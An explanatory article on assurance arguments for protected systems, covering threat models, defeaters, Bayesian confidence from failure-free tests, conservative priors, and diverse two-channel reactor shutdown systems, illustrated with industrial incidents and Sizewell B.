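# Assurance arguments for protected systems: threats, protections, valid behaviour and confidence

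## What an assurance argument for a protected system has to show

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a critical property such as safety or security in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, traces the practice to nuclear power, offshore oil and the process industries, where early cases were narratives about a plant's design and its hazards. As computers took over more control, engineers began to set out the argument step by step. Makers of cars and medical devices now write safety cases too, and interest in assurance cases for security is growing, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the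 method to advanced AI models.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that no feasible amount of testing would demonstrate the very low failure rates that critical systems require. The assurance case therefore has to explain why the design, tests and analysis together justify confidence.

### The parts of an argument

In an invented example, a town's heating plant runs its pumps and valves from controllers on a control network. Office staff send messages to those controllers over a single link, where the plant's engineers have put a filter. The filter forwards any message that matches its list of permitted messages and drops all others.

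The filter is a protection, something added to stop, detect or limit a threat. The threat model is the stated set of attackers, faults or events that the system must withstand, with their means and aims. Here it contains one attacker, who has taken over an office computer and wants to stop the pumps. Valid behaviour is what the system must still do for legitimate users once the protection is in place, such as obeying a command to raise the temperature. A missed threat is an attacker's message that the filter forwards, and a false block is a legitimate command that it drops.

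A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. The engineers' top claim might be that an attacker in the office cannot stop the pumps and that staff can still run the plant. Subclaims support the top claim, and evidence supports the lowest subclaims. Suppose the engineers replayed 2,000 attack messages and the filter dropped them all. Bloomfield and Rushby would have them use this result in two steps. The engineers would first claim only what they measured, that the filter dropped those 2,000 messages. They would then make the more useful claim that it drops every message capable of stopping the pumps, which requires a reason to think the 2,000 were representative.

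A sideclaim states the conditions under which a step of the argument is sound. For example, the step from "the filter stops attack messages" to "the attacker cannot stop the pumps" is sound only if the link is the sole route into the control network. Logically, a sideclaim is another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) treat it separately in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* because most of the remaining doubt is often about such conditions.

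A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater leaves the claim without adequate support, for example because the engineers tested last year's version of the filter. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, such as a log showing that an attack message reached a pump. Before the case is finished, whoever writes it must either answer each defeater or accept it openly as a residual doubt and show that its risk is negligible.

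### Five claims

For a protected system, the top claim rests on five others:

1. The threat model is adequate.
2. The protection handles each threat in the model.
3. Valid behaviour survives within a stated tolerance.
4. The protection adds no hazard of its own.
5. The assumptions behind all of this hold in use.

If the threat model has a gap, the rest of the argument can be true but useless. On 29 December 2025 an attacker shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a Polish heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, reconstructed the route in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). In the preceding days the attacker had twice failed to log in to the plant's firewall, but was already inside through a private mobile-data network that the electricity distribution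 company used to communicate with equipment at the plant. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack by that route. The plant's staff recovered quickly and customers did not lose heating. An assurance case about the firewall could have been entirely correct and still missed this attack, because the attacker got in by another route.

No test can prove that a threat model is complete, but stating what it includes and excludes makes it easier to dispute. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) studies monitors that sit between an industrial controller and the plant it runs. It assumes that malware in one or more controllers can forge or drop commands, falsify sensor readings and cooperate across controllers. It explicitly excludes tampering with the sensors themselves or with their signals on the network, so readers can challenge that exclusion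 if they think it unreasonable for a particular plant.

The protection has to handle every threat in the threat model, including combinations of actions that are harmless separately. If the heating plant's filter permits both "close the outlet valve" and "run the pump at full speed", an attacker could burst a pipe with two legitimate messages. Lanotte and colleagues avoid this by building each monitor from a rule about whole sequences of actions. At every step, the monitor allows the controller's action, suppresses it, or inserts a correct action before it. They prove that incorrect sequences cannot get through, a property called soundness, and they tested the monitors against five pieces of malware in a simulated water treatment plant.

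A filter that drops every message stops every attack, so the argument must address valid behaviour as well as soundness. Lanotte and colleagues also require transparency, meaning that the monitor must leave correct behaviour exactly as it was. Few protections can meet this standard, so the claim needs a tolerance. For the heating plant, it might be fewer than one false block in 10,000 routine messages, and none for an emergency stop. Valid behaviour can also be lost without an attack. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes one case in *ICCP Communication Failure Due to Firewall Patch Update* (2016). A transmission company installed a scheduled firewall patch and lost data links between its control centre and outside organisations for more than 30 minutes.

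A protection is also one more component that can break. In NERC's *Firewall Failure After Time Limit Exceeded* (2018), a firewall failed after running past a time limit, and a control centre lost contact with its field devices until staff forced a switch to the backup. The firewall had stopped working rather than misclassified a message, and the link would have stayed up without it. The vendor had published interim advice to reboot, but in technical bulletins, which the company treated as less urgent than security bulletins. Lanotte and colleagues prove that adding one of their monitors cannot bring a controller to a standstill or trap it in endless internal activity. Their proof covers only the monitor's logic, so a claim about the hardware that runs it needs separate evidence.

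The argument also has to show that its assumptions hold. Lanotte and colleagues require each monitor to be a physically separate device with no internet or USB access, secure channels to its controller, and no reconfiguration while it runs. One objection is that this only moves the problem from securing the controller to securing the monitor. They reply that the monitor enforces a rule drawn from the physics of the plant, so upgrades go to the controller and the monitor can stay sealed. This is a good reply as long as the monitor does stay sealed. Once a contractor connects a laptop to adjust it, the proof no longer applies to it. At the Polish plant, the distribution company's network was nominally private, but its configuration let any device on it connect to any other. CERT Polska found that this configuration is common in Poland, and advises plants to treat such networks as untrusted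 and include them in penetration tests.

### A failure rate in the claim, and confidence in the claim

Suppose the engineers claim that the filter misses fewer than one attack message in 1,000. That number is part of the claim and describes the filter. For a protection that acts only when something goes wrong, such as a reactor's shutdown channel, the corresponding number is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the protection fails to act when it is next needed.

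Confidence is the probability an assessor gives to the claim being true. An assessor might be 97% confident that the filter misses fewer than one attack message in 1,000. The 97% reflects what the assessor knows, so a new test report can raise it to 99% even though the filter hasn't changed.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the probability inside the claim internal and the confidence external, and they give a formula that joins the two. Let P be the confidence that the argument is correct, R1 the risk if it is correct and R2 the risk if it is not. The overall risk is then

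R = P × R1 + (1 − P) × R2.

A claim of a very small failure rate adds little assurance when confidence in the claim is ordinary. In an invented example, a filter misses one attack message in 1,000 if the assurance argument is correct and one in ten if it is wrong. With 97% confidence in the argument, the overall miss rate is 0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.1, or about four in 1,000, and about three quarters of that comes from the 3% chance that the argument is wrong. Reducing the claimed miss rate to one in 10,000 lowers the overall rate only to about three in 1,000. Raising confidence to 99% instead lowers it to about two in 1,000.

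People disagree about whether to put numbers on confidence. Critics say that numbers make the judgement behind them look more precise than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby concede the danger and cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on quantitative risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in the cold. They also cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted the words "fair chance" differently. As a compromise, they propose calculating confidence only after an argument has survived logical scrutiny and a search for defeaters. How much confidence is enough depends on the stakes. Haugen (2025), in *Building Confidence*, notes that an assessor risks both accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one.

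### Bayes' rule and the weight of evidence

Bayes' rule prescribes how evidence should change confidence. Write C for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(C | E) for the probability of C given E. Then

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E).

P(C) is the prior, the assessor's probability before taking the evidence into account, and P(C | E) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. The rule is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

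posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. It measures how well the evidence discriminates between the two cases. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the heating plant's filter is sound, which is odds of 4 to 1. A sound filter would pass a certain replay test 95% of the time and a flawed one 19% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 5. A pass therefore raises the odds to 20 to 1, or about 95% confidence.

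Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not change confidence in a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which testers use to judge whether an outcome is right. Its developers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. A good oracle and a bad one for the changed requirements would have produced the same validation record, so the record has no value as evidence about those requirements. Likelihoods are also practical to work with, because people find it easier to judge how probable an observation is, given some state of the world, than how probable that state is, given the observation.

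### A test that looks stronger than it is

Bloomfield and Rushby work through a case in which a system passes its tests and confidence that it is correct comes out at 99.49%. The inputs to the calculation show that testing accounts for less of that confidence than the figure suggests.

They begin with the specification, which an assessor is 99% confident is correct. The system built from it has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and a 50% chance if it is not. The test oracle also derives from the specification, so a bad specification usually means a bad oracle, which can fail a correct system or pass an incorrect one. They enter these judgements into Bayesian network software, which tracks such dependencies, and find that a correct system passes 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07%.

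The confidence before any test follows from the first two judgements:

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 98.51%.

So the assessor was already 98.51% confident before the test, which is odds of about 66 to 1. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 98.53 / 33.07, or 2.98, and raised the odds to about 197 to 1, which is the 99.49%. Most of that confidence came from the prior. An assessor who started at even odds would have reached only 75% after the same pass.

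A failed test lowers confidence only to 59.21%, so a system that has failed its tests is still considered more likely to be correct than not. Much of the problem is the oracle, because the test results depend on it and nobody has checked it. Checking an oracle directly is hard, so Bloomfield and Rushby add a check on the specification's testability, which is how likely tests derived from the specification are to reveal whether it is correct. In the improved version, testing goes ahead only if the specification scores high on testability.

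| | Testing alone | Testability checked first |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the test | 98.51% | 98.90% |
| Chance that a correct system passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Chance that an incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 2.98 | 7.5 |
| Confidence after a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Confidence after a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |

The final confidence rises only from 99.49% to 99.85%, but the remaining doubt falls from 0.51% to 0.15%, less than a third of what it was. The same test now has two and a half times the weight, and failing it now lowers confidence, which it didn't before.

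One of the published inputs is wrong, though. In Bloomfield and Rushby's table of pass rates, an incorrect system passes at most 30% of the time, so no weighted average of those entries can reach 33.07%. The printed inputs give about 14%, a likelihood ratio of about seven and a posterior of about 99.8%. The published results all follow if the 30% entry, for an incorrect system judged by a bad oracle, should be about 86%, and if the oracle's reliability is the average that the improved model implies before anyone checks testability. The same table and results appear in Rushby's 2015 paper, so the error is probably old. It affects how much evidence the test provides, but not the prior of 98.51%.

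Rushby says the probabilities were "plucked from the air" and that the exercise is useful because trying different values shows which evidence matters. The dependence on the prior is a more serious problem, because a favourable prior can make weak evidence look conclusive. One defence is conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior consistent with the few beliefs the assessor can justify. Assessors use it to infer failure rates from tests.

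### Adding up the doubts

The heating plant's engineers need two things to be true together: that the filter misses few threats and that it makes few false blocks. Suppose an assessor is 97% confident of the first and 95% confident of the second. The joint claim is false if either part is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the two doubts:

3% + 5% = 8%.

Confidence in the joint claim is therefore at least 92%. This minimum, called a Fréchet bound, holds however the two claims are related, and it is reached when they never fail together. Joint confidence is highest, at 95%, when the claim about missed threats fails only if the claim about false blocks fails too. If the two claims are independent, joint confidence is 0.97 × 0.95, or 92.15%, so proving independence would raise the engineers' confidence by only 0.15 percentage points above the minimum.

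The worst case is also fairly realistic for a filter. A list of permitted messages that is too short produces false blocks but few missed threats, and a list that is too long does the reverse. An error in the list therefore tends to break only one of the two claims, and doubts add in full when the claims fail separately.

The sum of doubts grows quickly with the number of claims. An assessor who is 95% confident in each of the five claims about a protected system can guarantee only 75% confidence in all five together. To guarantee 95% overall, the doubt about each claim must average no more than 1%. Real arguments have far more than five parts, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns that small doubts at the bottom of a large argument can become significant in aggregate. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum of doubts for general use, because it gives low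 confidence in the top claim of almost any argument, regardless of its structure. They offer other rules for claims that reinforce one another. The claims that the system misses few threats and that it blocks little valid behaviour do not reinforce one another, because even strong evidence that the filter stops attacks does not show that staff can still run the plant.

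## A reactor shutdown system: from failure-free tests to confidence

A reactor protection system monitors a nuclear plant and shuts down, or trips, the reactor when conditions become dangerous. Each occasion when it should act is called a demand. For example, if a coolant pump stops at full power, coolant flow drops and the core heats up, and the system has to trip the reactor before the heat damages the fuel. Engineers commonly build these systems from separate channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow rate, so that a single design mistake is less likely to disable every channel.

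The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, has two channels, either of which can trip the reactor on its own. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the primary channel as software of about 100,000 lines, made complex partly by features that test its own hardware and manage redundant equipment. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that this software was entirely correct. The secondary channel is hardwired and much simpler. It performs fewer functions, so it backs up the software only on the demands that both can handle.

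The software originally had to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 10,000. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that, during licensing in the early 1990s, nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the hardwired channel could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted the software on that basis, relying on the quality of its development and on static analysis, which examines code without running it. Extensive testing supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence only after the reactor had been licensed.

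Valid behaviour for a protection system is to leave the reactor alone while conditions are normal. A needless trip is a false block, which stops the plant generating electricity until its operators restart it. Either channel at Sizewell B can trip the reactor, so the second channel reduces missed demands but adds a second source of needless trips.

### Any one of two, or two of three

Suppose engineers feed simulated plant conditions to some channels. Each channel misses 1% of demands and trips falsely on 1% of healthy conditions, and the channels fail independently. If any one of two channels can trip the reactor, the system misses a demand only when both channels miss it:

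0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%.

It trips falsely when either channel does:

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

The engineers could instead install three channels and require two of them to agree. The system then misses a demand when at least two channels miss it:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%.

The same calculation gives the frequency of false trips. Two-of-three voting misses three times as many demands as one-of-two, but trips falsely only about one sixty-seventh as often. The better choice depends on how serious a missed demand is compared with a needless trip, and on whether the plant can afford a third channel.

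These figures depend on the channels failing independently, but Littlewood and Rushby report that careful experiments found that separately developed programs cannot be assumed to do so. The usual explanation is that some demands are harder than others. If one channel fails on a demand, that demand is more likely to be hard, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. For two channels with failure probabilities pA and pB, the probability that both fail is pA × pB plus a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both.

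To see the size of the effect, suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each channel misses half of these and about 0.5% of the easy ones. Each channel's overall miss rate is still 1%.

| | Any one of two | Two of three |
|---|---|---|
| False trips, independent channels | 1.99% | 0.03% |
| Missed demands, independent channels | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Missed demands, 1% of them hard | 0.25% | 0.51% |

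The one-of-two system now misses 25 times as many demands as before, and two-of-three voting still misses half as many as a single channel. Testing each channel separately would not reveal the difference, because each still misses 1% of demands. Directly measuring how often channels miss the same demand is about as hard as testing the whole system.

The healthy conditions in this example are separate test cases, but in a working plant "no demand" is a stretch of time. A channel that checks its sensors ten times a second makes more than 300 million checks a year, so even a very small chance of a false trip at each check could cause many false trips a year. Engineers therefore state missed demands as a probability per demand and needless trips as a rate per year.

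### From a run of passes to a confidence claim

Suppose testers submit n simulated demands to the software channel and it handles all of them correctly. Its true probability of failure on demand is an unknown number p. If p were known, and the demands were independent, the chance of n passes would be (1 − p)^n. An assessor who begins with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, can apply Bayes' rule and obtain a posterior over p. The density of that posterior is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, and the confidence that p is at most some bound b is

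P(p ≤ b | n passes) = 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1).

For 3,000 failure-free tests and a bound of 1 in 1,000, the confidence is 1 − 0.999^3001, or about 95%. Bishop and colleagues calculate that 99% requires 4,602 failure-free tests. Reducing the doubt from 5% to 1% therefore takes about 50% more tests.

The posterior mean is 1/(n + 2), which after 3,000 passes is 1 in 3,002. This is the assessor's probability that the next demand will fail. It is about a third of the 1 in 1,000 in the confidence claim, but there is a 37% chance that the true rate is worse than the mean, so an assurance case that quoted the mean as a rate established with high confidence would overstate its evidence. The mean is the right number for calculating the expected frequency of accidents. A claim that the channel meets a requirement needs the bound and its confidence.

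Both numbers depend on the test oracle detecting every failure and on testers choosing demands with the same probabilities as the plant will produce them. Suppose one kind of pressure fault makes up half of all real demands but only 300 of the 3,000 tests. Those 300 passes support 95% confidence only that the failure rate for pressure faults is below about 1 in 100. Failures at that rate on half of all demands would give an overall rate of 1 in 200, five times the claimed rate. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to recalculate the bound when the mix of tests differs from the mix of demands in operation.

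### Where testing runs out

For 95% confidence in a failure rate of b or lower, testers need roughly 3/b failure-free demands. Littlewood and Rushby consider testing feasible down to a rate of about 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 simulated demands. Other industries require much higher reliability. Some flight-critical functions on commercial aircraft must have a failure rate of no more than one in a billion per hour, and Bishop and colleagues mention railway signalling requirements a thousand times stricter than that.

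Littlewood and Rushby explain where the aircraft figure comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million flight hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none of these should occur in the life of the fleet, the allowed rate for each condition is about one in a billion per hour. Testing alone would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to show this at 95% confidence, or 300 times the fleet's lifetime flight hours. With a thousand copies of the software running continuously, the test would take more than 300 years.

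Successful service can't provide the missing evidence before the aircraft fly, and even a perfect fleet history would fall short by a factor of 300. Any high confidence in such a failure rate has to come mostly from the Bayesian prior, which would rest on something other than observed operation, such as a simple design or a proof.

### Using the least favourable prior

The uniform prior is convenient, but few assessors believe it. It assigns a probability of one half to the channel failing on more than half of all demands, and zero probability to the channel having no faults. An engineer has better information but usually cannot state a probability for every possible failure rate.

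At Sizewell B some of the reasoning seemed to go as follows: we are reasonably confident that the software is better than 1 in 10,000, so if we claim only 1 in 1,000 we can treat that as the true figure. Bishop and colleagues asked when this is justified. Suppose an engineer will state just one belief, a confidence of 1 − x that p is at most y. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts probability 1 − x exactly at y and probability x at certain failure. The probability that the next demand fails could then be as high as

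x + y − xy.

The sum includes all of the doubt x. To justify treating 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, the engineer would need 99.91% confidence in the figure of 1 in 10,000, far more than "reasonably confident".

The worst-case probability of failure falls quickly as the channel passes tests, because a channel that always fails cannot pass even one. With 99% prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000, this probability is about 1 in 95 before any tests and about 1 in 1,750 after 50 passes. No number of passes can bring it below 1 in 2,000, because the worst-case prior gives no probability to lower failure rates.

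This is conservative Bayesian inference in its simplest form. The limit of 1 in 2,000 disappears if the assessor also believes that the channel may have no faults. Let θ be the prior probability of no faults, and assume nothing about how the other 1 − θ is spread over possible failure rates. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) studied this version of the problem in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, looking for the lowest probability that the channel will handle the next m demands after n passes.

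If all the remaining belief sits at a single failure rate p, the answer from Bayes' rule is

R(p) = [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The denominator is the probability of passing n tests, and the numerator is the probability of passing those and the next m demands. If the belief were spread over many failure rates, the result would be a weighted average of values of R(p). An average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it, so the worst prior puts all of that belief at the p that minimises R(p).

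The worst case is a failure rate p low enough to escape the tests but high enough to cause a failure during the next m demands. If p is tiny, the channel will probably survive those demands, and if it is large, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it.

Take m = 10n, so the channel must survive ten times as many demands as it has passed. Write q for (1 − p)^n, the chance that a channel with failure rate p passes every test. Then

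R = [θ + (1 − θ)q^11] / [θ + (1 − θ)q].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

11θq^10 + 10(1 − θ)q^11 = θ,

and at that point R equals 11q^10. For θ = 0.95 the solution is q = 0.784, which gives R = 0.964. After 1,000 passes, for example, the assessor can be at least 96.4% confident of no failure in the next 10,000 demands. The worst case behind this figure is a channel that fails once in about 4,100 demands. It would have had a 78% chance of passing the tests, but has only a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000.

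The result depends on the ratio of m to n and on θ:

| Prior probability of no faults | Next n demands | Next 10n demands | Any number of demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 50% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99% |

Over a long future, the guaranteed figure is barely higher than θ. Testing raises it only from 95% to 96.4% for a period ten times as long as the tests. More tests extend the period for which the 96.4% holds, but they do not raise the figure for a given ratio of future period to tests. The worst-case probability that the channel has no faults also stays at 96%, because the worst-case failure rate shrinks as the number of tests grows.

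### Where a belief in no faults can come from

It can be easier to believe that a channel is perfect than that it fails only once in a million demands. Bishop and colleagues argue that the two beliefs rest on different kinds of evidence. An engineer might argue that a channel may be perfect because it does very little, has a very simple design and has passed formal verification. To claim that a channel too complex to be correct still fails less than once in a million demands, the engineer would have to estimate the extreme tail of a distribution, which experts do very badly.

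Littlewood and Rushby list the evidence that could support a high θ: a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a proof that the implementation satisfies it, and no failures in testing. They regard probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 as credible for suitable software, which correspond to θ between 99% and 99.99%. They concede that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities, and they deliberately use the weakest of these values in their own example.

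A developer's record could help estimate the probability that a new system is free of faults. If 18 earlier systems from the same process had all been free of faults, a uniform prior on the process's success rate would put that probability at 19/20, or 95%. But customers can observe only that a system hasn't failed yet, and some of the 18 may contain faults that no demand has triggered. The new system may also be harder to build than the old ones. A figure such as 95% is therefore a judgement informed by the record, and an assurance case should show how the conclusion changes at 90% or 50%.

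This belief is also fragile, because a single test failure refutes it. The guaranteed confidence in the calculation above then falls to zero, since the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule out a channel that nearly always fails.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution that covers failures as well as passes. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into any number of intervals and states a probability for each. The solution then finds the worst place in each interval to put that probability. The formula for θ above is a special case, with one point at zero and one interval for everything else.

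Salako and Muhammad also calculated how many more tests are needed when only part of the prior is known. After 4,602 passes, an assessor with a uniform prior has 99% confidence that the software will handle the next 46 demands. They then kept only that prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Reaching the same 99% confidence then took 46,861 passes. Both assessors assign the same probabilities to the three ranges, so the tenfold increase comes entirely from not knowing the shape of the prior inside them. With one failure during testing, the totals rise to 9,229 demands for the uniform prior and 52,320 when only the three probabilities are known.

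Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after a fault is repaired, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the test count from zero. In the example above, if the middle range extended to failure rates worse than about 1 in 4,600, then with a single failure kept in the record, no number of later passes could restore 99% confidence.

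### When more passes lower confidence

All these calculations treat the tests as independent, but there are ordinary reasons to doubt that. Similar demands may arrive in clusters, or a first failure may corrupt the software's internal state and cause more failures. The tests may all be easy, or the oracle may consistently miss a certain kind of failure.

Salako and Zhao analysed such doubts in two papers. The first, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), adds one parameter to the usual model, the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals the overall failure probability p, the tests are independent. If λ is greater, successes and failures come in runs. If λ = 1, the software either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would then pass every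 test with probability 0.9999, whether the series had ten tests or ten million.

Salako and Zhao gave three imaginary assessors different priors, each with only a 5% belief in positive dependence, and calculated the lowest confidence each could have in a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. As the passes accumulated, this lowest confidence rose at first but then, surprisingly, fell towards zero.

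A simplified example shows why. Before testing, an assessor considers three explanations:

- The software fails once in 100,000 demands, and the tests are independent (75%).
- The software fails once in 1,000 demands, and the tests are independent (20%).
- The software fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands, but dependence makes a clean record almost certain (5%).

Only the 75% explanation satisfies the claim of at most 1 in 10,000. Bayes' rule gives these results:

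| Failure-free tests | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 6,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | less than 0.1% |

The first few thousand passes rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, so confidence rises. After a million tests, software that fails once in 100,000 demands should have failed about ten times. A record with no failures is very unlikely at that rate, so the assessor has to conclude that the tests were not revealing failures.

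A possible lack of faults prevents the collapse, because perfect software also predicts a perfect record. In the second paper, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that confidence then levels off at

θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ],

where b is the claimed bound and φ is the prior belief in positive dependence. They assume φ is smaller than 1 − θ. For a reactor protection system with θ = 70%, a bound of 1 in 10,000 and φ = 5%, the limit is 93.3%. More passes cannot raise it, because they fit perfect software and uninformative tests almost equally well.

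Even a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the confidence bound. For 100,000 failure-free tests of software that cannot be perfect, Salako and Zhao calculate a 99% confidence bound of about 1 in 21,000 if the tests are certainly independent. With a 0.35% belief in positive dependence, the bound worsens to 1 in 10. This is because that belief grows as tests pass, until it exceeds the 1% doubt that a 99% claim allows.

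This result may be too pessimistic, since the worst case combines extreme dependence with a failure rate just beyond the limit, which few engineers would consider likely. But it shows that the assessor needs a reason to believe the tests could have revealed a failure, and another 100,000 passes do not provide one. Engineers could, for example, plant known faults in a copy of the software and check that the test equipment reports them. Salako and Zhao also find that a few real failures early in testing can eventually support more confidence than a perfect record, because they show that the tests are not bound to pass, but this requires a much longer run of passes afterwards.

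### A second channel that may be perfect

The hardwired channel at Sizewell B offers another way around the limits of testing. Littlewood and Rushby describe the software channel by its probability of failure on demand, pA, and the hardwired channel by the probability pB that it is not perfect. A perfect channel here is one that will never fail to do what safety requires, however long it operates. A channel that has been proved correct may still be imperfect, because the proof is relative to a specification that may be wrong.

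If either channel can trip the reactor, a demand goes unanswered only when the software fails and the hardwired channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect channel, which is that it fails whenever the software does. This gives

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB.

Multiplying the two failure probabilities was a mistake when both channels were fallible, because hard demands tend to make both fail. Multiplication is sound here because imperfection is a permanent property of the hardwired channel, not an event on a particular demand. The probability that this channel contains a fault is therefore the same whether or not a demand is hard for the software. With pA and pB both at 1%, the bound is 1 in 10,000, even if the fault in the hardwired channel affects exactly the demands that are hard for the software.

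The argument needs no estimate of the overlap between failures. But it leaves out the protection from an imperfect channel that still works most of the time, so the true failure rate may be much lower than the bound.

### When both estimates may be wrong together

An assessor does not know pA and pB exactly, and the two estimates may be linked. If the software fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the designers misunderstood the plant, which would make the hardwired channel suspect too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they understood it, in which case pA is 1 in 10,000 and pB is 1 in 1,000. If they did not, pA is 1 in 100 and pB is 1 in 10. Multiplying the average pA (about 0.0011) by the average pB (about 0.011) gives about 1 in 84,000. The correct calculation multiplies pA by pB within each case before averaging, and it gives about 1 in 10,000, more than eight times higher.

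Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, and assuming that any such fault makes the system fail. If C absorbs all the dependence between the estimates, then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's averages without common faults. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, following a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. With PA at 1 in 1,000 and PB at 1 in 100, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, better channels are useless unless the assessor also has better evidence about what they share.

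Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, ask what an assessor can claim without stating how the estimates depend on each other. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that pB is below 1 in 100. The product of these bounds is 1 in 10 million, but the guaranteed bound on the system's average failure probability is about 1 in 20, because the assessor's statements allow a 5% chance that the software always fails and the hardwired channel is certainly imperfect.

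The bound improves greatly, to about 5 in a million, if the assessor is also certain that pA is no worse than 1 in 1,000 and pB no worse than 1 in 10. Littlewood and Povyakalo give 1 in 100,000, but one term in their arithmetic is a hundred times too large. They also justify multiplying deliberately pessimistic figures for the two channels, which some assessors already do as a rule of thumb. The product is safe if each figure exceeds the assessor's average by at least one standard deviation.

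Another rule multiplies the two claimed limits and adds the doubts about them. If the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. As with any joint claim, the total doubt is at most the sum of the separate doubts, here 5% and 10%. The remaining 15% carries no upper limit on the failure rate, so it would be wrong to use 1 in 100 million as the expected rate in a plant-wide risk calculation.

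### Needless trips and faulty alarms

The second channel can also trip the reactor needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby treat this as a separate failure with its own probability of imperfection, because a channel that never misses a demand might still act without one. The rate of needless trips is at most the software's own rate plus the hardwired channel's rate if imperfect, multiplied by the probability that it is imperfect in this respect. Suppose the software trips needlessly once in ten years, and an imperfect hardwired channel would do so once in two years. With a 1% probability of imperfection, the total is

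0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.105 trips a year.

The second channel adds only 5% to the needless trips, whereas one like the first would have doubled them. Simplicity therefore helps with valid behaviour as well as with missed demands, but each claim of perfection needs its own evidence.

Some systems, such as aircraft in flight, have no safe state equivalent to a reactor's shutdown. Their designers may instead add a simple monitor that checks a complex system and raises an alarm when it behaves incorrectly. Littlewood and Rushby extend the product bound to this arrangement, adding a term for shared parts such as sensors. Their two examples show that a monitor can work as designed and still cause harm.

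In 1997 an Airbus A300, American Airlines Flight 903, stalled several times. A monitor was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as faulty data, and it triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor's logic had no fault, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of equipment failure, since the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

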